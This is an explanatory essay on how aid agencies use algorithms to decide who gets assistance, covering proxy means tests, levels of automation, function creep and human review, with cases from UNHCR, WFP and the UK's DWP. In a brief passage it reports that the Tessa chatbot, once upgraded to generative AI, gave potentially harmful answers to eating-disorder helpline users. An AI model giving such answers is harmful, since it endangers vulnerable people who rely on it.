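# Function creep and the drift from decision support to full automation in aid decisions

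## How an aid decision is made and where algorithms enter it

Aid agencies and governments use algorithms, sets of rules that a computer follows, to help decide who gets food, cash, benefits or care. Most of these tools start out as decision support, in which the software scores, ranks or recommends and a member of staff can overrule it. Critics warn of function creep, the gradual spread of a system into new uses without fresh agreement, and of officials who end up approving whatever the computer produces. The slippery slope version of this worry is that an agency that accepts an advisory tool today will probably end up with full automation later.

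"Aid" here covers humanitarian assistance, social benefits and publicly funded care. An aid decision determines whether a person or household receives assistance, how much, how soon, or whether it stops. In practice, it is a series of smaller decisions, and software can play a part in any of them.

### The stages of a decision

An aid decision starts with registration. A family gives names, ages and an address, often with fingerprints or a photograph, and staff enter them in a database. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, uses one called proGres, and much of what later happens to a refugee family depends on its record there. At this stage, agencies usually use software to find people who have registered twice. Staff at the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, spent years comparing fingerprint records and personal details by hand. WFP's *Every meal counts* describes photo-matching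 software that now checks large volumes of images in seconds. Software can also sort the paperwork. The platform used by Kela, Finland's social security institution, has no part in deciding who qualifies, but it processed more than 16 million attachments in 2024 and saved an estimated 38 person-years of work, according to the OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security*.

Needs assessment establishes what people lack, across a whole area or in a single home. After a disaster, WFP used to fly drones and have staff study the footage, which could take weeks. WFP reports that its tool DEEP scanned such images in hours and produced a map of the most damaged buildings. Such a map doesn't directly determine any family's ration, but it affects which neighbourhoods get help first.

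The next step is to decide who is eligible. Collins (2022), in *Mapping of Targeting and Prioritization Approaches*, reviewed more than 25 of UNHCR's country operations and found that their methods varied widely. Some operations help everyone of a given status, such as all refugees in a camp. Others select categories of household, fill in a scorecard for each family, apply a statistical formula to the registration data, or put each case before a panel of protection staff. Assessing households one at a time is expensive. The operations that did so mostly reached fewer than 20,000 households a year, and in the exceptions (Afghanistan, Mexico and Yemen) people were not in the database, so there was no data for a formula to use. This expense is much of the practical reason for using formulas, and it explains why one replaced home visits for Syrian refugees in Lebanon.

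The same criteria may also determine how much aid a household gets. In Rwanda, Collins found 19,130 refugee households classed as "highly vulnerable", which received enough cash for a full food basket, and 2,277 classed as "moderately vulnerable", which received enough for half of one. A highly vulnerable household wrongly classed as moderately vulnerable would stay on the list but receive half the cash it should.

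UNHCR distinguishes targeting, in which staff identify people who need help, from prioritisation, in which they choose among those people because the needs exceed the budget. A family can therefore be left out even when everyone agrees that it qualifies on need. Software can rank the households, and managers set the cutoff at what the budget can cover. With scorecards, managers sometimes have to move the cutoff while families are still arriving, and open a waiting list.

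Payments increasingly go to a bank account or a phone. The World Bank's *Digital Delivery Systems for Social Protection* (2025) describes biometric systems that confirm the recipient's identity at payment. Software also checks for fraud. WFP's *Anomaly Detection* tool searches cash-transfer data for irregular patterns, and OECD (2025) lists fraud detection among the common uses of AI in its member countries' social protection. A fraud flag only prompts someone to look, unless the rules freeze the payment until somebody clears it, which makes the flag itself an aid decision.

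The last step is the appeal, which can also involve an algorithm. AP (2026) reported in March that Nevada's employment agency was rolling out a Google-run tool for appeals over unemployment benefits, after disappointing accuracy had delayed it. A state employee still holds the hearing. The tool then reviews the evidence and the law and produces a ruling, which a person must approve, according to the local news site Carson Now. Humanitarian appeals are less formal. Some agencies reserve a share of places on the list, called an "appeals buffer", for families whom the criteria missed. When budgets are tight, even a family that wins its appeal may not get a place.

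### Kinds of algorithm

*Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Frota, 2026), written for the UN University by an official of the International Labour Office, divides automation into fixed rules, statistical formulas and machine learning. Language models are a fourth type.

A fixed rule applies conditions that people wrote down, and it gives the same answer for the same facts. Catalonia uses such a system for households that cannot pay their energy bills. Municipal staff upload the names, and the software fetches income and household data, applies the legal criteria and fills in the report that keeps the power on. Automation can exclude people from aid, but it can also help them get it. By one estimate the OECD cites, more than half of eligible households were missing out before the system existed because the procedure was so burdensome.

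A statistical formula also follows fixed steps, but its weights come from data. Anyone with the formula can repeat the calculation, though Frota observes that households rarely know the formula, or find it too complex to contest. A machine-learning model finds patterns in past cases that no person specified. It is often more accurate (Frota cites research from Togo and Indonesia) but much harder to explain. It does not solve the problem of outdated records, or of the many families who live near the poverty line and cross it from month to month.

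A language model learns from vast amounts of writing which words are likely to follow others, and uses this to generate text. It can summarise a case file or draft a decision letter with reasons, and if those reasons are fluent, the draft is easy to sign whether or not they are sound.

A system can take away an official's discretion without using AI. Kenya's cash programme for orphans and vulnerable children once had a poverty test of 17 yes/no questions, and a household with eight or more yeses counted as poor. A clerk could apply the test by hand, but a clerk who may not depart from it must fail a family with seven yeses, however desperate the family looks. The programme later switched to a statistical formula, after evaluations showed that the test was bad at identifying poor households. Serbia's Social Card registry, a semi-automated database, removed an estimated 22,000 to 27,000 people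 from support, in some cases because of cars they had long since sold for scrap or a funeral donation that counted as income. Its design also limited social workers' freedom to visit and check, as Frota recounts from an Amnesty International investigation.

Spencer (2021) notes in *Humanitarian AI* that no definition of AI is universally accepted. The OECD's definition is broad enough to include the Catalan rules. It is more useful to ask what staff may do with the result than whether a system counts as AI.

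### The proxy means test

Much aid depends on the proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from traits a visitor could observe, such as family size and housing. Chile began using one in the early 1980s, and the method spread to countries where many people work informally and the state has no reliable record of their income.

The World Bank's 2022 handbook, *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, sets out how analysts build one. They take a survey that measured both the spending and the traits of a sample of households. A regression, a standard statistical technique, then finds the weights that best predict spending from traits. After that the programme needs only the traits, which it can collect from everybody:

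predicted spending = base + (weight × trait) + (weight × trait) + …

In an invented example, a family of six has piped water indoors and cooks on firewood. The mother heads the household and did not finish secondary school. The programme helps households with predicted spending below $45 per person per month.

| Trait | Weight | Cooking on firewood | Cooking with gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | | 70 | 70 |
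| Six household members | −6 each | −36 | −36 |
| Piped water indoors | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| Head finished secondary school | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooks with gas | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Predicted spending | | $42 | $52 |
| Result | | Receives aid | No aid |

Suppose a neighbour moves away and leaves them a gas stove. That alone puts them $7 over the line. The formula counts the stove because households with gas tended to spend more in the survey, not because a stove makes people rich. Real weights can be just as uneven. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* gives an illustration in which cooking with gas has a weight of 0.56, indoor piped water 0.45 and secondary education 0.09. Such formulas usually predict the logarithm of spending. If this one does, gas alone raises a household's predicted spending by about 75 percent.

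If the family with the stove really spends $40 a head, they qualify but the formula leaves them out, which is an exclusion error. In the firewood version, the family's predicted spending is $42. If a son abroad sends money every month, so that they really spend $60, they receive aid meant for poorer people, which is an inclusion error. Moving the cut-off reduces one error but increases the other. If the programme accepted every prediction up to $55, the family with the stove would get in, but so would more families who are not poor, and the programme would cost more.

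Exclusion errors have two sources, which call for different kinds of human review. If the family sold the stove last year and the database still lists it, a clerk can correct the record and run the formula again. Collins calls this an implementation error and found that operations tend to concentrate on it. If the family still has the stove, the record is accurate and the formula has worked as designed, even though the family was wrongly excluded. Only someone who looks into the family's circumstances and has the authority to override the score can correct that error, and fewer operations attempt this.

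Frota cites research that puts exclusion errors above 70 percent in some cases, meaning that the test missed more than seven in ten of the people it should have reached. A simulation for nine African countries found that proxy means tests were good at screening out the better-off but also left out many of the poor. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* reports that result and accepts that the method is imperfect, but argues that proxy tests are meant for places where nobody can measure income directly. It adds that the alternatives critics prefer, such as giving aid by region or by age, are in effect formulas that use a single trait, and are even less accurate. Those alternatives are also simpler, and a family can understand them. The argument may be hard to settle for any particular programme. In an evaluation that went to its board in early 2026, for example, WFP found that it had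 too little data on inclusion and exclusion errors to judge how well its own targeting worked.

Analysts can reduce the errors somewhat by using quantile regression, which fits the weights to households near the bottom rather than to the average household. It did better than ordinary regression in most of the nine-country tests. Formulas also become outdated. Owning a mobile phone marked a family as comfortable fifteen years ago but no longer does in many countries, so the handbook advises reviewing formulas every two or three years. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* points out that aid itself changes the traits that formulas measure. For example, a family that spends its grant on a stove may no longer qualify for the programme.

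### From advice to automation

An agency can use the same formula to advise a caseworker or to replace one. The usual way to describe the range between these uses comes from engineering psychology. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out ten levels of automation. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, lists them in plain language in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard. The aid examples below are invented.

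| Level | What the system does | In an aid office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | A caseworker decides from the file |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen shows every available grant |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It shows three that fit the family |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends three months of cash |
| 5 | Acts once a person approves | Payment starts when the caseworker clicks |
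| 6 | Acts unless a person objects in time | Payment stops on Friday unless the caseworker steps in |
| 7 | Acts, then informs | The caseworker gets a list of families already removed |
| 8 | Acts, and informs if asked | The caseworker finds out by looking up the file |
| 9 | Acts, and informs only in cases that the system selects | Only unusual removals reach the caseworker |
| 10 | Acts alone | No caseworker sees the case |

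Up to level 5 there is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before the output takes effect. From level 6 the output takes effect unless a person stops it. Suppose a system recommends ending aid to 200 families and the caseworker never gets to the last 50 files. Those 50 families keep their aid at level 5 but lose it at level 6. When a task carries more uncertainty and risk, the FAA standard advises designers to go no further than level 4, where the system suggests a preferred option. The FAA wrote the standard for aircraft and air traffic systems, and it does not bind aid agencies, but a decision about a family's food seems to carry that kind of uncertainty and risk.

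One programme can operate at several levels of automation at once. Parasuraman and colleagues apply the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An agency might fully automate the search for duplicate records but have a panel choose who gets aid.

The scale describes what a design permits, which may differ from what happens in practice. Under formal automation, the rules let the output take effect and no person can change it at that stage, as with the tool that now assesses older Australians for home care. Under de facto automation, a person formally decides but almost always accepts the output. According to Frota, this happens when the caseworker is technically in the loop but lacks the authority, time, information or incentive to challenge the recommendation. Skip Daly, a Nevada state senator, expects the referees who sign the appeal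 rulings to start deferring to the output as they become familiar with it. "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it," he told colleagues, according to The Nevada Independent. The agency's spokesperson put the human review at 10 to 30 minutes a case.

Formal automation is fairly easy to establish because it is written in the regulations or the staff manual. Establishing de facto automation takes evidence about behaviour, starting with how often staff override the tool by replacing its result with a different one. Even a very low override rate is ambiguous. Reviewers who accept 98 percent of recommendations may have stopped thinking, or they may be carefully checking a tool that is right 98 percent of the time. The way to tell is to look at what they do when the tool is wrong.

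## Function creep: what it means and how it happens

Critics use the term "function creep" both when people rely more and more on software whose function stays the same and when software is put to uses it wasn't bought for. The Nevada senator who expected referees to start deferring to their appeals tool was worried about the first. Critics usually mean the term as an accusation, but for a long time nobody had worked out exactly what the accusation was. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, pointed out that hundreds of publications a year used the term but no one had ever written a paper about the concept.

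### Koops's definition

Bert-Jaap Koops, a Dutch law scholar, defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data. In an invented example, a refugee camp's ration database checks fingerprints at the food counter so that nobody collects twice. In its second year, logistics staff start using the log of missed collections to work out how much flour to order. In the third, camp managers use it to list families who may have moved away. In the fourth, a family that misses two collections comes off the ration list until it registers again.

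By the fourth year the change is transformative. The database, once used to establish who someone was, now determines whether they receive food. Using the log to order flour was also a new use, but no family's ration depended on it. On this definition, function creep requires the system to end up doing a different kind of thing, so a new use alone isn't enough.

"Imperceptibly" qualifies "transformative". The managers in the example noticed every change, since they made them, but they may not have noticed that the changes added up to a system for cutting people off. Function creep could therefore happen even if an agency announced each step in a newsletter. In a longer abstract of the paper, Koops uses imperceptibility to distinguish function creep from innovation, arguing that the change causes concern partly because people have not acknowledged it as one that needs discussion.

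Because the change is transformative, it is contestable, which only means that the agency owes people an argument for it. The reasons for accepting a fingerprint check at the counter don't cover striking families off a list, so somebody could reasonably object. The objection might fail if, for example, the camp is short of food and the absent families really have left.

Without these conditions, the term covers too much. The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom made this complaint in *If we're serious about technology, we need to stop creeping around* (2017). If function creep is any gradual widening of a technology's use beyond its original purpose, then a lot of innovation and art would qualify. So would an agency's use of its registration photographs to reunite lost children with their parents.

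Koops's wording is still hard to apply, because a change can be obvious at headquarters and invisible in the camp. For aid decisions, a more practical test is whether the use of a system has changed gradually and consequentially without anyone newly deciding that the change is acceptable. Decisions leave records in minutes, contracts and regulations, so an outsider has some chance of checking whether one was made.

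Several more ordinary problems resemble function creep. One is feature creep, a project management term that TechTarget's *scope creep* lists among the things that slow a project down. If the future users of a half-built registration app keep asking for more buttons, the app arrives late, but it still registers people. Another problem is a model that performs poorly or gets worse over time. A poverty formula that still treats a mobile phone as a sign of comfort is doing what it always did, with poorer results. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) admitted that one of its fraud models "is not working as effectively as we would expect" and was flagging a disproportionate number of foreign nationals. Those applicants have good reason to complain, but the model's function has not changed. Finally, if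 a parliament debates and approves a new use for a database, the result may be as bad as anything function creep produces, but critics then have to challenge the decision itself.

### Is repurposing an exception?

Arif Kornweitz, who studies AI ethics and humanitarian ethics, disagrees with this approach. *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz's essay for the AI Now Institute, argues that developers build face recognition and other algorithmic systems to be repurposed. An employer who installs a system to control entry to a site can also use it to track attendance and, in a pandemic, to check for face masks. Kornweitz calls function creep the "modus operandi" of any algorithmic system, and argues that the word "creep" treats a routine event as a malfunction and implies that somebody had the system under control beforehand. On this view, a system's "proper" purpose is whatever the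 people with the power to define it say it is, and it is more useful to ask who those people are than what that purpose is.

Kornweitz counts Koops among those with a "standard view", who blame function creep on a system's technical properties and hope to contain it with regular reviews. This seems a little unfair, because Koops relates function creep to policy spillovers and ratchet effects, which are about institutions, and his word "proper" already implies that people have to set the standard. They really seem to disagree about how much to expect from asking agencies to notice and justify their own changes.

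Kornweitz also overstates the case, which holds up much better for data than for formulas. A system that could be repurposed won't necessarily be, and some systems are much easier to repurpose than others. Kenya's old poverty test of 17 yes/no questions had very few other uses. The weights in a proxy means test come from one country's household survey and are of little use in another country. The registration data fed into such a formula is easier to repurpose, because a police force, a bank or a hostile government might want names, fingerprints and family ties.

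The dispute affects when an agency should consider the risks of repurposing. If repurposing is exceptional, an agency can collect what it needs and watch for departures from the plan, but if it is normal, the agency should consider what the worst plausible later user would do with the data before collecting any, and sometimes it should not collect fingerprints. The dispute also affects how strongly any one case can support a slippery slope argument. If systems acquire new uses all the time, another new use is likely, but most new uses presumably don't end in disaster, and the fact that an agency has extended a tool is little evidence of where it will stop.

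European law supports Koops to some extent. The purpose limitation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars them from processing it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Kornweitz replies that it is not always clear what counts as incompatible, and that police and intelligence agencies have mandates broad enough to override the principle. The law scholars Stefano Fantin and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou have proposed building the limit into police software, which would pause a doubtful use of data until a person cleared it. Kornweitz objects that a pause can also do harm, for instance to someone who needs the processing to get identity documents.

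Purpose limitation has another gap that matters for aid. It restricts what an agency may use data for, but does much less to limit how much weight the agency gives an output. For example, a vulnerability score might start as one item in a family's file and become the only one that counts. The score's purpose would still be to decide who gets cash, so the change could comply with purpose limitation.

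Expansion of use, in which an agency applies a tool to new purposes, people or data, differs from expansion of authority, in which the tool's output gains weight in the same decision. Dedyaev (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*. Dedyaev reserves "function creep" for systems that begin to do more than their designers intended, and argues that the term does not cover systems that keep their official role while shifting from helping claimants towards policing them. Dedyaev's test for such a shift is whether the state or the claimant bears the consequences of a false alarm.

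### How systems acquire new functions

Many of these changes start with data that an agency already has. Carrigan (2015), in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, quotes the media scholar Mark Andrejevic, who calls the reuse of data "all but irresistible". The same techniques can score credit risk, find fraud, predict which customers will soon switch phone companies and look for terrorists. Similarly, once a registration database holds ages, addresses and family ties, an agency can answer a new question with a query instead of months of survey visits.

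The second use can also look cheaper than it is. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, says DWP has no estimate of what its first fraud model cost to build and run, because it cannot separate that cost from its wider spending on data analytics. A manager who proposes the next model can therefore cite savings but has no separate cost figure to compare them with.

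Shared systems make reuse even cheaper. DWP officials told the auditors that Denmark has around 100 machine-learning models to help tackle fraud. The Danish government first spent three to four years making its data accurate and consistent across public services, and the officials said modelling on this scale would be impossible if systems couldn't exchange data. Joining up the records is the expensive part, so a government that has already done it has a strong reason to use them again.

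*Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* (Coppi 2026), a report for the digital-rights organisation Access Now, draws on 70 interviews and finds that humanitarian agencies' adoption of AI has been slow and limited, with most systems still at the pilot stage. Senior managers told Coppi that tools needing deep integration with other systems have high upfront costs and uncertain benefits. This counts against the idea that algorithms spread through aid work under their own momentum.

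But Coppi also finds that looking at formal adoption misses most algorithmic features, which enter agencies "by the backdoor", through updates and add-ons to products that staff already use. Some are built into cloud services where users never see them. Procurement teams check a product when they buy it, largely for price and compliance, but the supplier keeps changing it afterwards. Even large agencies told Coppi that they were uneasy about upgrades that went beyond the original scope, and that contracts and non-disclosure agreements often made these risks harder to deal with.

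A supplier can change a product substantially after an organisation has adopted it, as happened with a chatbot first called Karim. An NGO developed Karim with the start-up X2AI to support displaced young people in Lebanon, but the chatbot, which followed fixed rules, never got past the prototype stage. X2AI later renamed itself Cass and the chatbot Tessa, and the US National Eating Disorders Association adopted it, allegedly to replace helpline staff. Cass then upgraded Tessa from scripted answers to generative AI, which composes its own replies. Tessa began giving potentially harmful answers that its researchers had never written, and it went offline. The association's leaders say that nobody told them about the change and that they would have refused it, while Cass says the contract allowed it.

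Tessa fits Koops's definition well. Its official purpose stayed the same, but it changed from a system that could only repeat approved sentences to one that could say anything, and according to the association, the buyer found out afterwards. Tessa gave advice and made no aid decisions, but the same thing could happen to case-management software, where an update might add a suggested priority beside each family's name.

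Staff also bring in tools themselves. In a survey of 2,500 aid workers cited by Coppi, 93 percent had tried AI tools, while only 8 percent of organisations had integrated them. Trying a tool doesn't mean using it regularly, and most of the use may have been for emails and proposals. But a caseworker who pastes case notes into a free chatbot and asks which family sounds worse off has brought software into an aid decision without anyone else knowing. Because the chatbot is free, procurement checks would not catch this.

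Donors and governments can demand data. Humanitarian organisations adopted biometric systems early and quickly over the past decade. Coppi finds that adoption has since levelled off amid controversy, and that support outside health and vaccination now comes mainly from a few global agencies and from local organisations working where donors, accountability rules or security policies require biometrics. The slowdown therefore does not extend to the organisations least able to refuse. Governments have more leverage than donors because an agency cannot work in a country without its government's permission.

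### Refugee and asylum data

The Rohingya registration in Bangladesh is probably the gravest humanitarian case that critics cite. From 2018, UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government jointly registered refugees who had fled Myanmar, most of them after the army's attacks of 2017. The refugees received identity cards, which they needed to get aid. Bangladesh then passed details of at least 830,000 people to Myanmar so that Myanmar could assess who might return. Human Rights Watch reported this in June 2021, after interviewing 24 refugees. Most of them said they had been told the registration was for aid. Their receipts had a ticked box agreeing to share their data with Myanmar, but were in English, which most of them could not read. Human Rights Watch also criticised UNHCR for not carrying out a full assessment of the risks to the refugees' data.

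UNHCR denied any wrongdoing and said its staff had explained the purposes of the exercise, asked each family separately for consent to share data with Myanmar, and made clear that families would get aid whatever they answered. If that is right, repatriation was a declared purpose from the start and the transfer was an open decision, though one may still think it reckless. If the refugees' account is right, a register for food and shelter became a list for the government that had driven them out, and they learned of it too late to object. Twenty-four interviews cannot establish what staff told hundreds of thousands of people. But an English tick-box is poor evidence of consent, and even on UNHCR's account, the people put at risk may have been unable to notice the change. In this case a government put the data to a new use, but no algorithm was given a role in deciding aid.

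Eurodac, the EU's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, also acquired new uses, but in public. It began operating in 2003 to help determine which member state should handle an asylum claim. A 2013 regulation allowed police forces and Europol to search it when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes. A 2024 regulation added facial images and lowered the minimum age from fourteen to six. EU legislators made and published each of these decisions, and the EU's data protection supervisor objected to police access before they approved it. Critics often cite Eurodac as a textbook case of function creep, though it is hard to call the change imperceptible when officials were arguing about it in print. Eurodac shows that a system can expand far beyond its original purpose even when legislators openly vote on each step.

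Critics of WFP's partnership with Palantir feared that aid data would be put to a new use, though nobody has shown that this happened. WFP announced the partnership with Palantir, a US data-analytics company with close ties to intelligence agencies, in 2019 as a way to streamline its logistics. Local partners also enter aid recipients' biometric data into SCOPE, a WFP database. Kornweitz recounts that Red Crescent workers in Syria feared the Assad government would think they were supplying data to American agencies and retaliate. According to WFP, Palantir had no access to SCOPE. Kornweitz reasonably points out the risk that logistics data may still reveal things about groups of people.

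Kornweitz concludes that function creep can occur without any change in what a system does, because a merely possible use put people in danger. That danger was a good reason for WFP to think harder about its choice of partner, but it seems better to call this a loss of trust. If a suspected use counts as function creep, an agency's denial can never settle whether function creep occurred, and the term no longer distinguishes agencies that misuse data from agencies that people distrust.

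### The UK's benefit models

DWP has a longer public record of applying one technique to successive uses. It pays Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay. After DWP let people apply for advances online, auditors found about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. DWP responded in part with a machine-learning model. The model's official record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, gives its purpose as assessing the risk of advance requests before payment.

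The model learns from past claims and scores each new request. Requests above a threshold go to a caseworker, and DWP holds the payment until the caseworker responds. According to the National Audit Office, DWP tries to keep caseworkers from deferring to the model by hiding the score and mixing in a control group, so they don't know whether the model made a referral. The results have been modest. Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, put the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years in a letter to MPs, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*. Those savings came from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected after the model had flagged them.

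DWP had meanwhile begun to try the technique elsewhere. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* lists pilots covering people who live together, self-employment, capital and housing. By October 2025 the National Audit Office counted four further models in development. Three look for undeclared partners, assets and self-employment earnings, and the fourth is to help staff find and correct fraud and error in Universal Credit claims more generally. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November 2026 that DWP was testing a model to select claims for review, possibly the fourth of these. DWP said that staff would make all the decisions, while researchers warned that some claimants could be at a disadvantage.

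More is at stake in these reviews than in advances, because they can affect the income a household lives on. An advance is a single payment to someone who has just applied. In a Targeted Case Review, an agent goes back over a claim already in payment, asks for evidence and interviews the claimant. However, software already helped choose these cases before the new model. The National Audit Office describes selection rules that DWP derived from data analysis, with some cases picked at random as a check. The new model would replace or supplement those rules, and a person would still carry out the review.

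DWP has been slow to disclose any of this. According to Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*, the charity learned of the advances model from the department's 2021–22 accounts and believed this was the first confirmation that DWP was using machine learning against fraud. DWP assessed the model's fairness in early 2024 but withheld the results, saying that publishing them would help fraudsters. It briefed MPs in private in June 2025 and published a later assessment that July. Trendall reports that DWP redacted 17 fields in the official transparency record it eventually released for the model. Welfare advisers had a similar experience with the case reviews. In a forum thread titled *'There will always be a human intervention'*, one adviser describes asking for DWP's data protection assessments. DWP had blacked out a whole section in one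 document, and in the other had left only the sentence used as the thread's title.

MPs have also struggled to get a full picture. In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That may well be accurate, since the advances model refers requests to caseworkers and a case review is not a fraud investigation. But an MP relying on the answer would not have learned that the advances model existed, or that DWP was developing others. The reply listed the case reviews among DWP's measures against fraud, with no mention of AI.

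Whether this is function creep depends on whether a deliberate decision inside the department is enough to rule it out. The change was gradual, and it has consequences for people whose claims are correct. But DWP developed each model deliberately, told the auditors about its plans, and expected to decide on deployment after testing, which looks more like a planned expansion with poor disclosure. The difference may be slight for a claimant, since nobody outside the department had much chance to contest the move from advances to existing claims as it happened. Koops's definition captures that complaint better than a test that any decision inside the department would satisfy.

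### Does wider use bring more authority?

A tool that is put to more uses is likely to have more influence over decisions, partly because it increases caseworkers' workload. Suppose ten caseworkers each have seven hours a day to check flagged files, and the tool flags 140 files a day. Each file gets half an hour. If the agency extends the tool to several new checks and it flags 560 files a day, each file gets seven and a half minutes. The rules haven't changed, and the caseworkers can still overrule the tool, but they have much less time to find a reason to.

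People may also adjust their goals to suit the tool, which the political theorist Langdon Winner called reverse adaptation. The digital-ethics teaching page *function creep* describes this as one of the causes of function creep. If the cash, shelter and school-fees teams all use the same vulnerability score, staff may start to treat the score as the definition of "vulnerable". A caseworker who thinks a family is desperate despite its good score then seems mistaken.

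Dedyaev adds a political reason. Officials can count money saved and violations detected within a budget year, but they can't so easily show that they prevented a crisis, so routine pressure pushes a system towards control. Dedyaev calls this a ratchet because reversing the shift usually takes a court, a new law or a scandal. The argument is based on six American cases, and DWP fits it only in part. Since 2023–24 DWP has had a savings target for its counter-fraud work, the kind of pressure Dedyaev describes. But it kept developing new models after the first had saved very little, so measurable success can't be the whole explanation. DWP could instead cite its finding that the model was about three times better than random selection at identifying fraud risk.

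The British record also suggests that a system's authority does not always grow with its uses. While DWP was adding uses for its system, it reduced the effect of a flag on claims. It used to put Universal Credit claims on hold when the system flagged them. A senior official, Neil Couling, told MPs that the department had stopped doing this routinely after feedback from claimants and elected representatives, according to the news report *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. Flagged advances still wait for a caseworker, with a median delay of one day.

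DWP also hired more people for its case reviews, which began in February 2022 with seven agents at one site. By April 2024 there were 3,100 agents, and by January 2025 a contractor had supplied about 2,600 more, who must hand any decision about entitlement to DWP's own staff. DWP spent around £358 million on the reviews over three years. Unlike the overloaded office in the example, DWP added staff as the work grew, which suggests that wider use reduces human judgement mainly where an agency adds work without adding reviewers. A welfare ministry with billions in overpayments to recover can justify the extra staff, but a humanitarian agency that has just lost a large part of its funding probably cannot.

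A tool can also gain authority without being put to a new use. Australia's home-care tool was still used to assess older people for the same kind of help, but assessors lost the power to override it.

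## Why a human stays in the loop

Australia kept its home-care assessors even though they can no longer override the tool. Organisations keep people in automated processes for at least five reasons, some of which apply even when the person cannot change the result.

### Reasons for human review

The most familiar reason is to catch errors. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector*, a training guide from May 2026, warns that AI tools can produce plausible but false information, and that acting on it can direct aid away from the people who need it most. A reviewer prevents this only by correctly overriding the tool. For yes-or-no decisions, review improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are correct. Suppose a tool sorts 1,000 families into eligible and ineligible and gets 50 of them wrong. If a reviewer overrides 40 results and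 is right about 30, the review removes 30 errors and adds 10, so the total falls to 30. If the reviewer is right about only 10, the review removes 10 errors and adds 30, so the total rises to 70.

A reviewer who never overrides the tool leaves all 50 errors in place, and in experiments reviewers have often deferred to a tool even when it was wrong. Such a reviewer could still list suspicious results for the developers, which might help next year's applicants but not the 50 families. Finding the errors also means checking the 950 correct results. That is probably worth doing when a family's food is at stake, and much less clearly so when the software only sorts attachments, though the guide claims that acting on a flawed finding is always worse than spending the time to check.

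People can also see circumstances that a formula's data omit, such as a mother who has stopped eating so that her children can. Vinck and Pham (2026), in *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*, report a related weakness in language models they have been testing on interviews and other qualitative data. The models did reasonably well with needs that people state directly, such as hunger or shelter, but less well with discrimination and physical safety, which people may describe indirectly out of fear or shame. A caseworker who notices such a problem but has no power to act on it can at best refer the family to another programme.

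Applicants may want someone who is accountable to them. An article in Alternatives Humanitaires observes that software doesn't take responsibility for anything, though it can respond patiently to an angry applicant. *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid* (Kapila, 2026) describes two Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. One was wrongly struck off a food register and got back on within a day because a chatbot passed her problem to a human decision-maker. The other, an elderly man who could not update his biometrics, lost his aid and found nobody to appeal to. Kapila's piece is an opinion column and gives no source for the stories, so they work better as illustrations than as evidence. The first refugee needed someone with the power to put her back on the register. A clerk without that power can help by listening and explaining, but can't correct the mistake.

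The remaining two reasons mainly benefit the organisation. Some laws put stricter conditions on decisions made without human involvement, so an agency may add a person to avoid those conditions. The law in question determines whether a person who never changes a result is enough.

An agency may also keep a reviewer to protect itself from blame. If a decision ends badly, it can tell donors or journalists that a member of staff approved it. McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve (2026) make a more defensible version of this point in *The governance gap in humanitarian AI*, which argues for independent assurance of humanitarian AI. They write that after a failure, an organisation with a recognised standard has to show that it followed the standard, rather than explain why it acted as it did. This is reasonable if the standard is demanding, but if the standard only requires a signature, a reviewer who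 never changes anything meets it. That reviewer may even be safer for the agency than one who makes changes, because after a bad override the agency has to explain why its staff ignored the tool.

Nominal review, in which the reviewer lacks the power, time or information to change the result, can protect an agency from blame and perhaps from legal trouble while doing almost nothing for applicants. An agency drifting towards automation therefore has good reasons to keep a human reviewer. A promise to keep a human in the loop rules out formal automation, but an agency can keep that promise while the system makes the decisions in practice.

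### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The best-known legal limit on automated decisions is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a benefit would normally qualify. The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a human reviewer, but under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, revised in 2018, a token reviewer doesn't count. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

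The Court of Justice of the EU considered what happens when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the decisions.

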